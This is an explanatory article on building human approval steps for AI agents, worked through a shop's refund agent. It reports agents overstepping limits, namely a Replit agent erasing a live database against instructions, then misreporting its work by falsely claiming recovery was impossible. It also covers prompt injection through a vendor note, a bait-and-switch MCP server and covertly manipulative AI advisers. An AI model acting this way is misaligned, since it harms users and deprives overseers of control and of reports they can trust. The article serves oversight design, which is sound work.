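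If an action is irreversible and has no draft stage, the person has to decide before it happens. Suppose an agent emails a customer a $200 voucher and then asks an employee, "Approve this voucher?" The screen may have the same two buttons as a real approval request, but clicking "refuse" doesn't remove the voucher from the customer's inbox. The employee never has actual control over the email, only perceived control that lasts until they try to use it.

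The screen should label such a message as a notice. A notice is still useful because the employee can apologise, cancel the voucher if the shop's terms allow it, or stop the agent from sending more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling users clearly when an action can't be undone and offering the best alternative, such as a follow-up email.

### Scales of autonomy based on the user's role

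Engineers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely, and mentions the later levels for self-driving cars. For AI agents, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes scales based on the agent's performance, the agent's role and the user's role.

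Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed the scale based on the user's role in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*:

1. **Operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. **Collaborator.** The user and agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads but asks for the user's advice and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may not be able to take over.
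4. **Approver.** The agent involves the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action.
5. **Observer.** The agent works alone. The user can read its activity log and has only an emergency off-switch.

A person approves the agent's plan at the third level, while at the fourth the agent shows its plan only for information. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's ability, so a shop could buy a very capable agent and still require a person's approval before every payment.

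Writers who adopted the scale describe the observer at its top level differently. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* gives the observer only the ability to monitor, while Safin and Balta let the observer intervene. Someone who can cancel a single refund is on the loop, unlike someone who can only read about it. Someone who has to shut down the whole agent to stop a refund may hesitate to do so over $120. A buyer who hears that a product is "level 5" should ask whether the observer can cancel single actions, only shut down the whole agent, or only monitor.

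The user's role also doesn't show how much harm an agent could do, so Safin and Balta add a second scale for what the agent can access or change, from text that someone gives it to final changes in official records. An agent that only reads new laws and writes summaries may be acceptable with an observer, while one that files contracts may need an approver.

### What products do and what the Singapore Consensus recommends

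Recent products let users change where in the process they decide. Claude Code Docs' *Choose a permission mode* describes several modes for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent asks before most file edits, commands and network access. In another mode, it edits files without asking. In plan mode, it explores before changing anything. In auto mode, an automatic reviewer checks actions in place of the user. The newest versions start most interactive sessions in auto mode.

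Users can add rules to these modes. A rule that forbids a tool applies in every mode, even the one that otherwise skips permission checks, and an explicit "ask" rule still triggers a permission request in auto mode. According to Claude Code Docs, the mode without checks is only for isolated machines, so the isolation limits any damage, rather than a person's review.

The Singapore Consensus, a 2026 statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing the risks of agents. According to the report's principle on human oversight, people can't approve every action once agents carry out long, complex chains of them. The report recommends choosing points for human decisions according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and combining approval before an action, monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight.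 Agents that prove reliable can then be given more freedom.

The companion report gives examples of such combinations. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's tools for building agents let a user either confirm an action or take control to change its details. The companion report also recommends that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent through controls the agent can't tamper with. Summer Yue needed such a control when her agent ignored her messages.

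In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including banking, energy and defence. Nearly all agreed that having a human in the loop to approve the AI's actions was the current default, and one bank required it for all its AI systems. Many expected to move to a human on the loop, who supervises instead, as their confidence grew. Before making that change, an organisation should sample the agent's work and measure how often it is wrong.

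The shop could combine positions in a similar way. Its payment tool would reject any refund above the price of the order, and refunds over $137 would need an employee's approval. Smaller ones would wait ten minutes in a list where staff could cancel them, and someone would check 50 of them each evening. The agent would pass legal threats to a lawyer. The $120 refund for the torn coat would go out after ten minutes without approval, unless staff cancelled it. If the agent tried to refund $1,200 for the same coat, the payment tool would reject the refund before it reached an employee.

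## Building a pause that gives the person real authority

Under the shop's rules, any refund over $137 waits for an employee to approve or refuse it. Buttons for this are easy to add, but they look the same whether or not they control the payment. If the agent can pay without the employee's click, or the software pays an amount the employee never saw, the employee has perceived control but not actual control.

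For the click to count, the system has to do five things:

- stop before the action takes effect
- keep the work so far while the person decides, even if that takes days
- show the person the exact action
- let the person approve, change or refuse it
- carry out only what the person approved

### Blocking the action outside the agent

*Authorization you build*, a lecture from the University of Texas at Austin, describes a July 2025 failure by an agent on the software-building platform Replit. On the ninth day of an 11-day project, the agent ran a command that erased the live database, including records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, despite repeated instructions not to change the code. It then falsely reported that recovery was impossible. Nothing stopped the command because the instructions were only words the model could ignore, and the agent's login worked on the live database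 as well as the test one. Summer Yue's request that her agent confirm before acting was also only words that the model could ignore.

According to the lecture, an agent running unattended has nobody to ask, so approval exists only where a developer builds it. The shop's agent should therefore not have the login for the payment system. It should only be able to submit a proposed refund to a separate program, which holds the login and pays when it finds a valid approval. The shop also has to close other routes to the money, such as a browser the agent could use to open the payment company's website. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, adds that agents should not be able to change their own permissions.

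A person should approve an exact action, not just a goal. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse. ASD (2026) responded by recommending that a person review and approve agents' actions. But to protect the other customer, the approval request would have had to mention the waiting list, not just "book the class".

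### One $400 refund, step by step

At 11:50 on Monday, a customer writes that a $400 jacket arrived with a broken zip. The agent looks up the order, checks the returns policy and proposes refunding the $400 to the card used for the purchase.

Ordinary software checks the proposal before an employee sees it. UT Austin distinguishes between whether software can read a request, whether the request refers to real things, and whether this agent is allowed to make it. A correctly formatted refund request for an order that doesn't exist passes only the first check. Without the other two, the employee has to catch mistakes that a database lookup would have found.

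The software then saves the proposal and the facts behind it, such as the price and the absence of any earlier refund. The agent can now shut down. Cloudflare's tools can hold a request this way for months. If the shop kept the proposal only in the agent's working memory, a restart would erase it. The customer might hear nothing, or the agent might start again from the email and propose something different.

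At 11:52 the employee receives a request with the exact amount, the recipient and enough evidence to judge them. The software has also calculated a digest of the proposal, a short code that changes if any detail changes, so a $4,000 refund would have a different digest from a $400 one.

The employee approves the refund at 1:10. In UT Austin's design, the approval contains the digest, the approver's identity, an expiry time 15 minutes later, and a random number. The digest prevents the agent from using the approval for a $4,000 refund instead, and the random number prevents it from using the approval twice. If the software stored only "refund approved", the record would not show which refund the employee had approved.

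The employee could also reduce the refund to $350 because the customer is keeping the jacket. The software should then cancel the original proposal, create a new one with its own digest, and treat the employee's edit as approval of that version. Sending the edit to the agent as an instruction is riskier because the agent might misread it. Its revised proposal would therefore need a new approval.

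A refusal also has to last. An agent still trying to satisfy the customer could get around it by proposing four $100 refunds, each below the $137 limit. The software should apply the limit to the total refunded on the order and, after a refusal, block further refunds on that order until an employee reopens the case.

Just before paying, the software checks that the saved facts are still true. If a colleague refunded the same customer by phone at 12:30, for example, paying now would bring the total to $800. UT Austin recommends stopping when something relevant has changed and preparing a new proposal rather than relying on the old approval. The shop has to decide in advance which facts are relevant. If a new phone number cancelled the approval, employees would have to approve the same refund again needlessly.

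The software then sends the $400 and checks the result with the payment company, because the agent's own report may be false, as it was about the Replit database. It records the payment number and the amount in a receipt. The employee should also see the outcome, such as "$400 sent" or "Refused, no money sent", because people seem to feel more in control when they can see that their choice changed something.

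### Preventing a double payment after a restart

Suppose the software sends the $400 refund at 1:11 and crashes before the payment company replies. When it restarts, it finds an approved refund with no receipt. If it pays again, the customer receives $800, although the employee approved only one $400 refund.

Making the approval single-use doesn't solve this by itself. If the software marks the approval as used before it pays, a crash between the two steps could leave the customer unpaid. If it marks the approval afterwards, a crash could lead to a second payment.

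The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the software attaches to every attempt at the same payment. A payment company that receives the same key twice pays only once. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that requires these keys for every tool that changes something. If a key appears again within 24 hours, the system returns the first result without repeating the action. Agents may repeat a call because it timed out, the reply was unclear, or they lost part of their earlier context. A 24-hour window would not protect the shop if the software crashed on Friday and restarted on Monday.

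The choice of key also matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent, the type of action, the action's details and a time window. If the window is an hour and the software recalculates the key for each attempt, attempts at 1:59 and 2:01 will have different keys and both may go through. For payment systems that don't accept keys, the paper recommends confirming that the first attempt did not succeed before retrying, though simultaneous attempts can still produce duplicates.

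A key calculated only from the refund's details can cause the opposite mistake. If a customer bought two $400 jackets and both have broken zips, the second refund looks like a repeat of the first, and the software may block it. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) warns of this problem and advises against relying only on identifiers that the model supplies. Checking for repeats also won't catch new mistakes. After a crash, the agent might work through the complaint again and send a $400 voucher, which doesn't match any earlier action. The paper's experiments motivated its recommendations but did not test them.

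The shop can avoid most of these problems if its software creates a unique number when the employee approves the refund, saves it before paying and uses it for every payment attempt. After a crash, the software should retry the saved proposal without having the model recalculate the refund. Cloudflare's system for coding agents works similarly. After an approval, it reruns the same program, takes the results of completed calls from a log and carries out the approved call.

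### Time limits and safe defaults

The request and the approval need separate time limits. The request can stay open for days because no money moves while it waits, but the approval should expire quickly because the facts behind it may change. UT Austin's 15 minutes would suit a shop that pays as soon as an employee approves. A shop that sends all its refunds at midnight would need a longer limit so that afternoon approvals don't expire before payment, and it would then rely more on the check just before paying.

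If nobody answers a request to approve a refund, the safe default is not to pay. UT Austin's rule for programmers is never to treat an absent operator as permission. A system that pays after an hour without an answer gives the employee only a veto, even if the button is labeled "approve", so it has a human on the loop by Baum and Laux's definition.

Refusing by default protects the shop's money but not the customer, who may wait a week for a refund that any employee would have approved. Cloudflare's example code sends a reminder after four hours, passes the request to a manager after 24 hours and lets it expire after seven days. The shop could use the same schedule and tell the customer that a person is reviewing the claim. If the request expires, the software should reopen the complaint as unanswered, since nobody has decided that the customer is wrong.

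Waiting for approval is sometimes more dangerous than acting. If the agent notices at 3 a.m. that someone is spending stolen gift cards, waiting until nine for approval would let the theft continue. The shop could allow the agent in advance to freeze suspicious cards until morning, because an employee can unfreeze them, but still require approval to cancel them. ASD's guidance recommends that agents stop and escalate to human reviewers when a situation is uncertain, but a designer still has to work out what "stop" means in each case. An agent halfway through moving stock between two warehouses may need to finish or reverse the move before stopping.

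In emergencies, UT Austin allows a "break-glass" route around normal approval, with stronger identity checks, more detailed logging and a review afterwards. Without the review, employees could start using this route whenever normal approval was slow.

### Who may approve

The software should take the approver's identity from a login and check that this person may approve this type and size of refund. The agent must not be able to supply the name. Cloudflare's sample screen sends the name "admin" whenever anyone clicks "approve". That is fine for a demonstration, but a shop that copied it would record "admin" as the approver of every refund.

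Neither employees nor customers should approve refunds on their own orders, even though customers are the agent's users in the ordinary sense. A customer can confirm the card number, but only the shop can approve the refund.

UT Austin recommends two approvers, or the emergency route, for irreversible and destructive actions such as deleting data. Two approvers working independently would together catch 96% of mistakes if each catches 80%, but only about 25% if each catches 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test. Real pairs may do worse because each person may assume the other has checked carefully. The software can at least require two different people, as Cloudflare's example does, and hide each decision until both have answered.

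ASD's guidance suggests having several agents agree on actions with moderate stakes, and having a person also approve when the stakes are high. But agents built on the same model may share blind spots, and an approver who knows that three agents have already agreed may look less carefully.

### Competence, time, information and freedom to refuse

All of this software can work perfectly and still carry out a bad decision. Mitchell and colleagues point out that having an overseer does not ensure reliable oversight, and that official frameworks list overseers' duties but include little about whether people can realistically perform them.

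Mitchell and colleagues cite the "irony of automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that as a system does more, its human operators get less practice and become less prepared to step in. An employee who used to decide 30 refunds a day knows which excuses are common and what a worn lining looks like. A new employee who has only ever approved the agent's proposals may never learn this. Mitchell and colleagues want organisations to adopt practices that preserve people's skills. The shop could do this by having each employee decide a few refunds a week before seeing the agent's answer.

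The shop also has to give approvers enough time. If 40 refunds a day need approval and each takes three minutes to check, someone needs two hours for the job. If the shop adds this to a full day of other work, the employee can only keep up by checking less. Approvers also need information from sources other than the agent, such as the order and the customer's photo, because they can't tell from the agent's summary alone whether the agent has misread something.

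Finally, the employee must be free to say no. A manager who ranks staff by how many refunds they clear per hour penalises those who stop to investigate. The screen can also penalise refusals, on a smaller scale, if approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation. The shop should make giving a reason either required for both or optional for both. It should also accept that some refusals will turn out to be wrong. If employees get into trouble for wrong refusals but nobody notices bad approvals, their safest choice is to approve everything.

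### The record

The record lets the shop reconstruct who decided what, and check whether the approved action was the one that happened. For the $400 refund, based on UT Austin's outline of a receipt, it might contain:

| Stage | Entries |
|---|---|
| Before the decision | The exact proposal and its digest, the price and refund history at 11:52, and a way to correct a mistaken payment |
| Decision and payment | The employee's identity, the time and content of the decision, the approval's single-use number, the results of the last check, and the login that made the payment |
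| Afterwards | The payment company's reference number, the amount it actually sent, and the message to the customer |

The audit table in Cloudflare's example has columns for the decision, the person, the time and the reason, but none for the amount or recipient. Someone investigating a disputed refund would have to look those up elsewhere, and they might have changed since the decision. Cloudflare calls the table immutable, but nothing in the example code prevents later edits. ASD's guidance recommends running agents where they can't write to the logs, and recording their tool use in a form people can read.

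The record should include refusals too. ASD's guidance recommends prioritizing reviews of high-risk incidents, including cases where a person refused an action. In the shop, a cluster of refusals might show that the agent is misapplying the policy on sale items.

### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Commission's online edition of the text, the people who oversee such a system must be able to:

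- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

These abilities have to be "appropriate and proportionate" to the case. None of them requires the system to wait for approval, so a human on the loop could often satisfy this list. However, the article requires a human in the loop for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum if they consider it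 disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that organisations often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. The organisation must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

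Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which became law in July, postponed the date for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay. Systems already in use before these dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

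An agent that only handles retail refunds is probably not high-risk. But IAPP stresses that classification under Annex III depends on a system's purpose and how an organisation actually uses it, so calling it "just a chatbot" doesn't rule out high-risk status. If a shop used the same agent to rank job applicants, the rules on high-risk systems would apply to that use.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest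 the decision. The right to contest also made loan decisions seem fairer in Yurrita and colleagues' experiment.

Having an employee approve whatever the agent proposes doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Refusing a loan is usually significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but refusing a $400 refund rarely is. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the article, so anyone designing for it should check the current text.

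### The power to refuse in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of technical rules that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, says that a person "SHOULD" always be in the loop and able to refuse an agent's use of a tool. It also recommends asking users to confirm sensitive operations and showing them what the agent is about to send to a tool.

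In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that developers may ignore for a good reason, while "must" marks a requirement. A product can therefore follow MCP's binding rules without ever letting anyone refuse a tool call. The user's application provides the option to refuse. The standard message it sends to call a tool contains the tool's name and the details of the request but no proof that a person approved it, so the tool can't be used to check whether the application asked.

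In the July version, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) lets a tool's server respond to a request by requesting more information. The user's application collects the answer and sends it with the original request. The server can put any information it will need later into a block of data that the application returns unchanged, so the server doesn't have to store anything while it waits.

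The rules for protecting that data resemble UT Austin's rules for approvals. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to treat the returned data as possibly altered by an attacker. It recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry and a digest of the original request. It also warns that these measures don't guarantee single use, so a server that needs an answer to work only once must enforce that itself. Without that check, a shop could pay the same approved refund twice.

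The server still can't be sure that a person answered, because the specification lets the application collect the information "from the user or other sources". For a $400 refund, the shop should ask the employee to approve on the shop's own page, behind the shop's own login. MCP lets a server ask the user to open a separate web page, which Cloudflare suggests for payments and granting access to other services.

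A permission can also stay in force after the tool it covers has changed. The NSA warns that a server that users have already approved can often change what it does or which data it reads without new approval. In one demonstration with WhatsApp, researchers built a malicious server that gave harmless instructions when the user installed it and switched to harmful ones after its second use. An employee who clicks "always allow" for a tool that looks up orders may later find that the tool can edit them. The shop's software could save a digest of the tool's description with the permission and ask the employee again whenever the description changes. That would miss a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same, so the shop should also limit what the tool's login can reach.

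## Showing the approver enough to judge

An employee who has full authority to refuse a $400 refund still can't use it well if the request leaves out the reasons to refuse. To judge the refund, the employee needs to know:

- exactly what the agent will do, and to whom
- the evidence, taken from its source and not only from the agent's summary
- everything that will change as a result
- whether anyone can undo it
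- what happens if the employee refuses or nobody answers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends most of these for an approval screen, including a colour that marks how easily someone could undo the action. But it puts the reasons for the action in a panel that users have to expand, and fills it with the agent's own reasoning and earlier steps. That panel is a poor place to look for the agent's mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can give misleading accounts of what drove their actions, and that people often mistake fluent writing or citations for signs of accuracy.

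Here are a poor and a good request for the refund on the jacket with the broken zip, with invented details:

| | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "Process refund for faulty item?" | Pay $400.00 to the card ending 4417, which the customer used for this order |
| Evidence | "The customer qualifies under our policy." | The customer's email and photo, the order (price $400, delivered nine days ago) and a payment history with no earlier refund |
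| Agent's judgement | Missing | The zip had a manufacturing fault. If the cause was wear, the policy offers a free repair instead |
| Gaps | Missing | The photo doesn't show the label, so this may be a different jacket |
| What changes | Missing | $400 leaves the shop's account, the complaint closes and the customer receives the attached email |
| Undo | Missing | Only if the customer sends the money back |
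| Refusal or no answer | Missing | No money moves, and the complaint stays open for a person to answer |

If the agent misread the price and proposed $4,000, the poor request would look the same, but the good one would show $4,000 beside an order for $400. The software has to take the price directly from the shop's records, because if the agent supplies it, one misreading could put the same wrong figure in both the proposal and the evidence.

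Pochampally and colleagues also recommend making an agent's advice look different from an action it is about to take. In a chat window, "I suggest refunding $400" can look much like a request to pay $400, and an employee may click "OK" just to acknowledge the advice.

### Four versions of an approval request

An action can look harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user allows the agent to email the auditor and the file has an ordinary name, so the request doesn't show that the file contains what the user said not to send.

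The researchers tested four designs for approval requests on 80 volunteers. Each person used one design to judge 12 proposals, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the request showed | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
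| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

The last design quoted the user's original instructions and described the combined effect of the agent's steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It linked this description to the events it was based on so people could check it, but left them to decide whether the action broke the instructions.

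Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Whether organising the information also helped is less certain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer bad proposals with the last design than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They also decided about five seconds faster. This fits with *When Should Users Check?*, in which participants had trouble finding problems in long logs. But for violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad proposals with either design, possibly because one sentence is too short to explain a long chain.

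Stating the combined effect would also help the two employees who separately approve a refund and a replacement for the same torn coat. The second request could include the sentence "This customer will have received a $120 refund and a new $120 coat."

People took 17 seconds longer with the fuller request than with the short description, and they refused 14.2% of good proposals instead of 8.3%. If the employee's time costs $30 an hour and refusing a good refund costs $5 in goodwill, the fuller request costs the shop about 43 cents more for each correct refund proposed. But it would save about $123 on average for each wrong $400 refund proposed, so it is worth using if more than about 0.35% of these proposals are wrong. The true saving is probably smaller, because people who rarely see a bad proposal may look less carefully than the volunteers, for whom half the proposals were bad.

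Approvers also depend on the software that works out the combined effect. In a separate test on 120 bad proposals, the researchers' software flagged 107, was inconclusive on six and missed seven. An approver who trusts the summary may approve those seven more readily than without it. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice when such a summary is wrong.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

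Even a complete and accurate request can sway an approver, because it usually includes the agent's conclusion. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how strongly an agent's preferences influence experts.

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what, used Anthropic's Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to recommend whether the cooperative should extend an advisory service to all its farms or end it. They made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure a farm's success by crop per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

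A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour in each of these decisions and in the final recommendation. Participants didn't know this. The agent had to argue honestly for that option and drop it if the data clearly contradicted it.

Participants chose the agent's side on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the earlier decisions may have shaped the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four analytical preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time.

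Afterwards, more than half of the participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but when explaining them, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

On 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. The researchers think many participants had no opinion yet. On 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

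Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge several limitations, which KIberblick also reports. They told the agent to take sides and used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had at most two years' experience of data analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But an agent isn't neutral without instructions to take sides either, since one chose the same five options in 91% of runs in a separate check.

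The agent settled most of the judgement calls, but following it wasn't necessarily a mistake, since both options were defensible. It also seems to have improved the rest of the work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without.

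### Why feeling independent isn't enough

The trial shows that people can feel a decision is theirs without having made it independently. Participants who always followed the AI agent were as confident in their recommendations as everyone else. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a similar effect without AI, in an experiment where researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the estate agents as much as the students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

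People can find an adviser helpful even when its advice is bad. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave some AI advisers a hidden goal of promoting worse options. In financial decisions, these advisers shifted people's preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called them helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of decision.

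An employee who approves the $400 refund also accepts the agent's conclusion that the zip was faulty rather than worn. If the request doesn't mention that conclusion, the employee may never consider it, but may still feel responsible for the whole decision. The shop therefore can't tell whether employees are exercising independent judgement by asking them or by checking whose name is on each approval.

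### Prompting the approver's own judgement

Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest asking for the employee's opinion before showing the agent's, but didn't test this.

An older experiment that Hossain and colleagues cite offers some evidence for the approach. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one that had them decide before seeing it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a shop that chose its approval screen by asking employees which they liked might reject the one that protected it best.

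In the shop, the software could show an employee the complaint, the photo and the order but hide the agent's proposal. The employee would enter a decision and then see whether the agent agreed. If this added two minutes to each of 40 refunds a day, it would take another 80 minutes, so the shop might use this step only for large refunds and those that depend on judgement.

Asking employees for their answer first won't stop them from changing their minds once they see the agent's. In the coin-flip trial, participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Some switches make sense, because the agent's answer may reflect something the employee missed. But for large refunds, the software could save the employee's first answer and send any disagreement to a colleague who hasn't seen either answer.

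Another remedy is to show the approver the alternatives. The agent in the trial influenced people by "making the case for only one option", and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest having agents give the best argument for each option, but they didn't test this either. Turner suggests writing a similar rule into the agent's standing instructions. The good request for the jacket briefly covers the alternative by mentioning that a worn zip would qualify for a repair. A routine refund may involve no real choice, and inventing an argument against it would waste the employee's time and might lead them to refuse the refund.

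A request should also show what is uncertain. Because agents are often overconfident, "the photo doesn't show the label" is more useful to an employee than "94% confident", and it helps the employee see what to ask the customer for. Hossain and colleagues' software similarly reports "unknown" when its records are incomplete, rather than treating the action as safe or forbidden. In one test where the software blocked every unknown case, withholding some of its records reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 83.3% to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending such cases to a person and stating what is missing. Their last request design showed gaps in the evidence, and people's confidence matched their accuracy better with it than with the log. But the design changed several things at once, so the improvement may have had another cause.

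Careful checking can mean finishing less work. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. Participants who delegated more work to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they completed less of the test.

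### Whether people and AI do better together

Helping an approver judge well is worthwhile only if the approver improves on what the agent would do alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments on how well people and AI perform together. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

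The effect of combining people with AI depended largely on which performed better alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that when people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%.

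The type of task mattered too. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the combinations lost performance on decisions but gained on creating content. Taken alone, the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, which left open the possibility that the losses would disappear as AI systems and ways of using them changed.

Newer studies haven't supported this. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same three researchers, analysed 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the results included the AI working alone. It shrank to 0.20 when the researchers removed outlying experiments. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers,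 and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments where each handled different parts of a task, though the researchers caution that this doesn't prove dividing the work caused the improvement. Dividing the work would still make sense for the shop. The software could compare the refund with the order price while the employee looked at the photo of the zip.

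Approving refunds is a decision task, so an employee who reviews a good agent's proposals may well make the final decisions less accurate. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 refunds of $400 and gets 50 wrong. If the employee did as well as people using Hossain and colleagues' best design, they would stop about 38 of the wrong refunds but also refuse about 135 good ones. Mistakes would rise from 50 to about 147.

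But these mistakes don't cost the same. Without the employee, the shop would lose $20,000 on wrong refunds. With the employee, it would lose about $5,800, including the employee's time and $5 in goodwill for each valid refund refused. The employee would make decisions less accurate but save the shop more than $14,000. The $5 figure assumes that customers can easily get a mistaken refusal corrected. If they can't, 135 people would each lose $400, and those losses would barely appear in the shop's accounts.

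## Keeping approvals few enough to be read

With Hossain and colleagues' best request design, volunteers stopped about three in four bad proposals, but each volunteer judged only 12 proposals, half of them bad. A shop employee might see 40 refund requests a day, nearly all of them fine. People who review requests like these for long tend to develop approval fatigue and click "approve" without reading. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity, another company that builds agents, identify approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to confirm each action.

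### Why people stop reading

One cause is habituation, a weakening response to something that keeps happening without consequence. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* worried about permission requests at first but found them all similar: "So after that, I stopped caring". Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the paper's survey questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The last figure is probably too low, since people may not notice or admit that their attention has slipped.

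Real problems are also rare. If 1% of the shop's 40 daily requests are wrong, the employee gets a bad one about every two and a half days. Someone who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time, saves two hours a day and may never hear about the mistakes, so nothing in the job rewards reading the requests.

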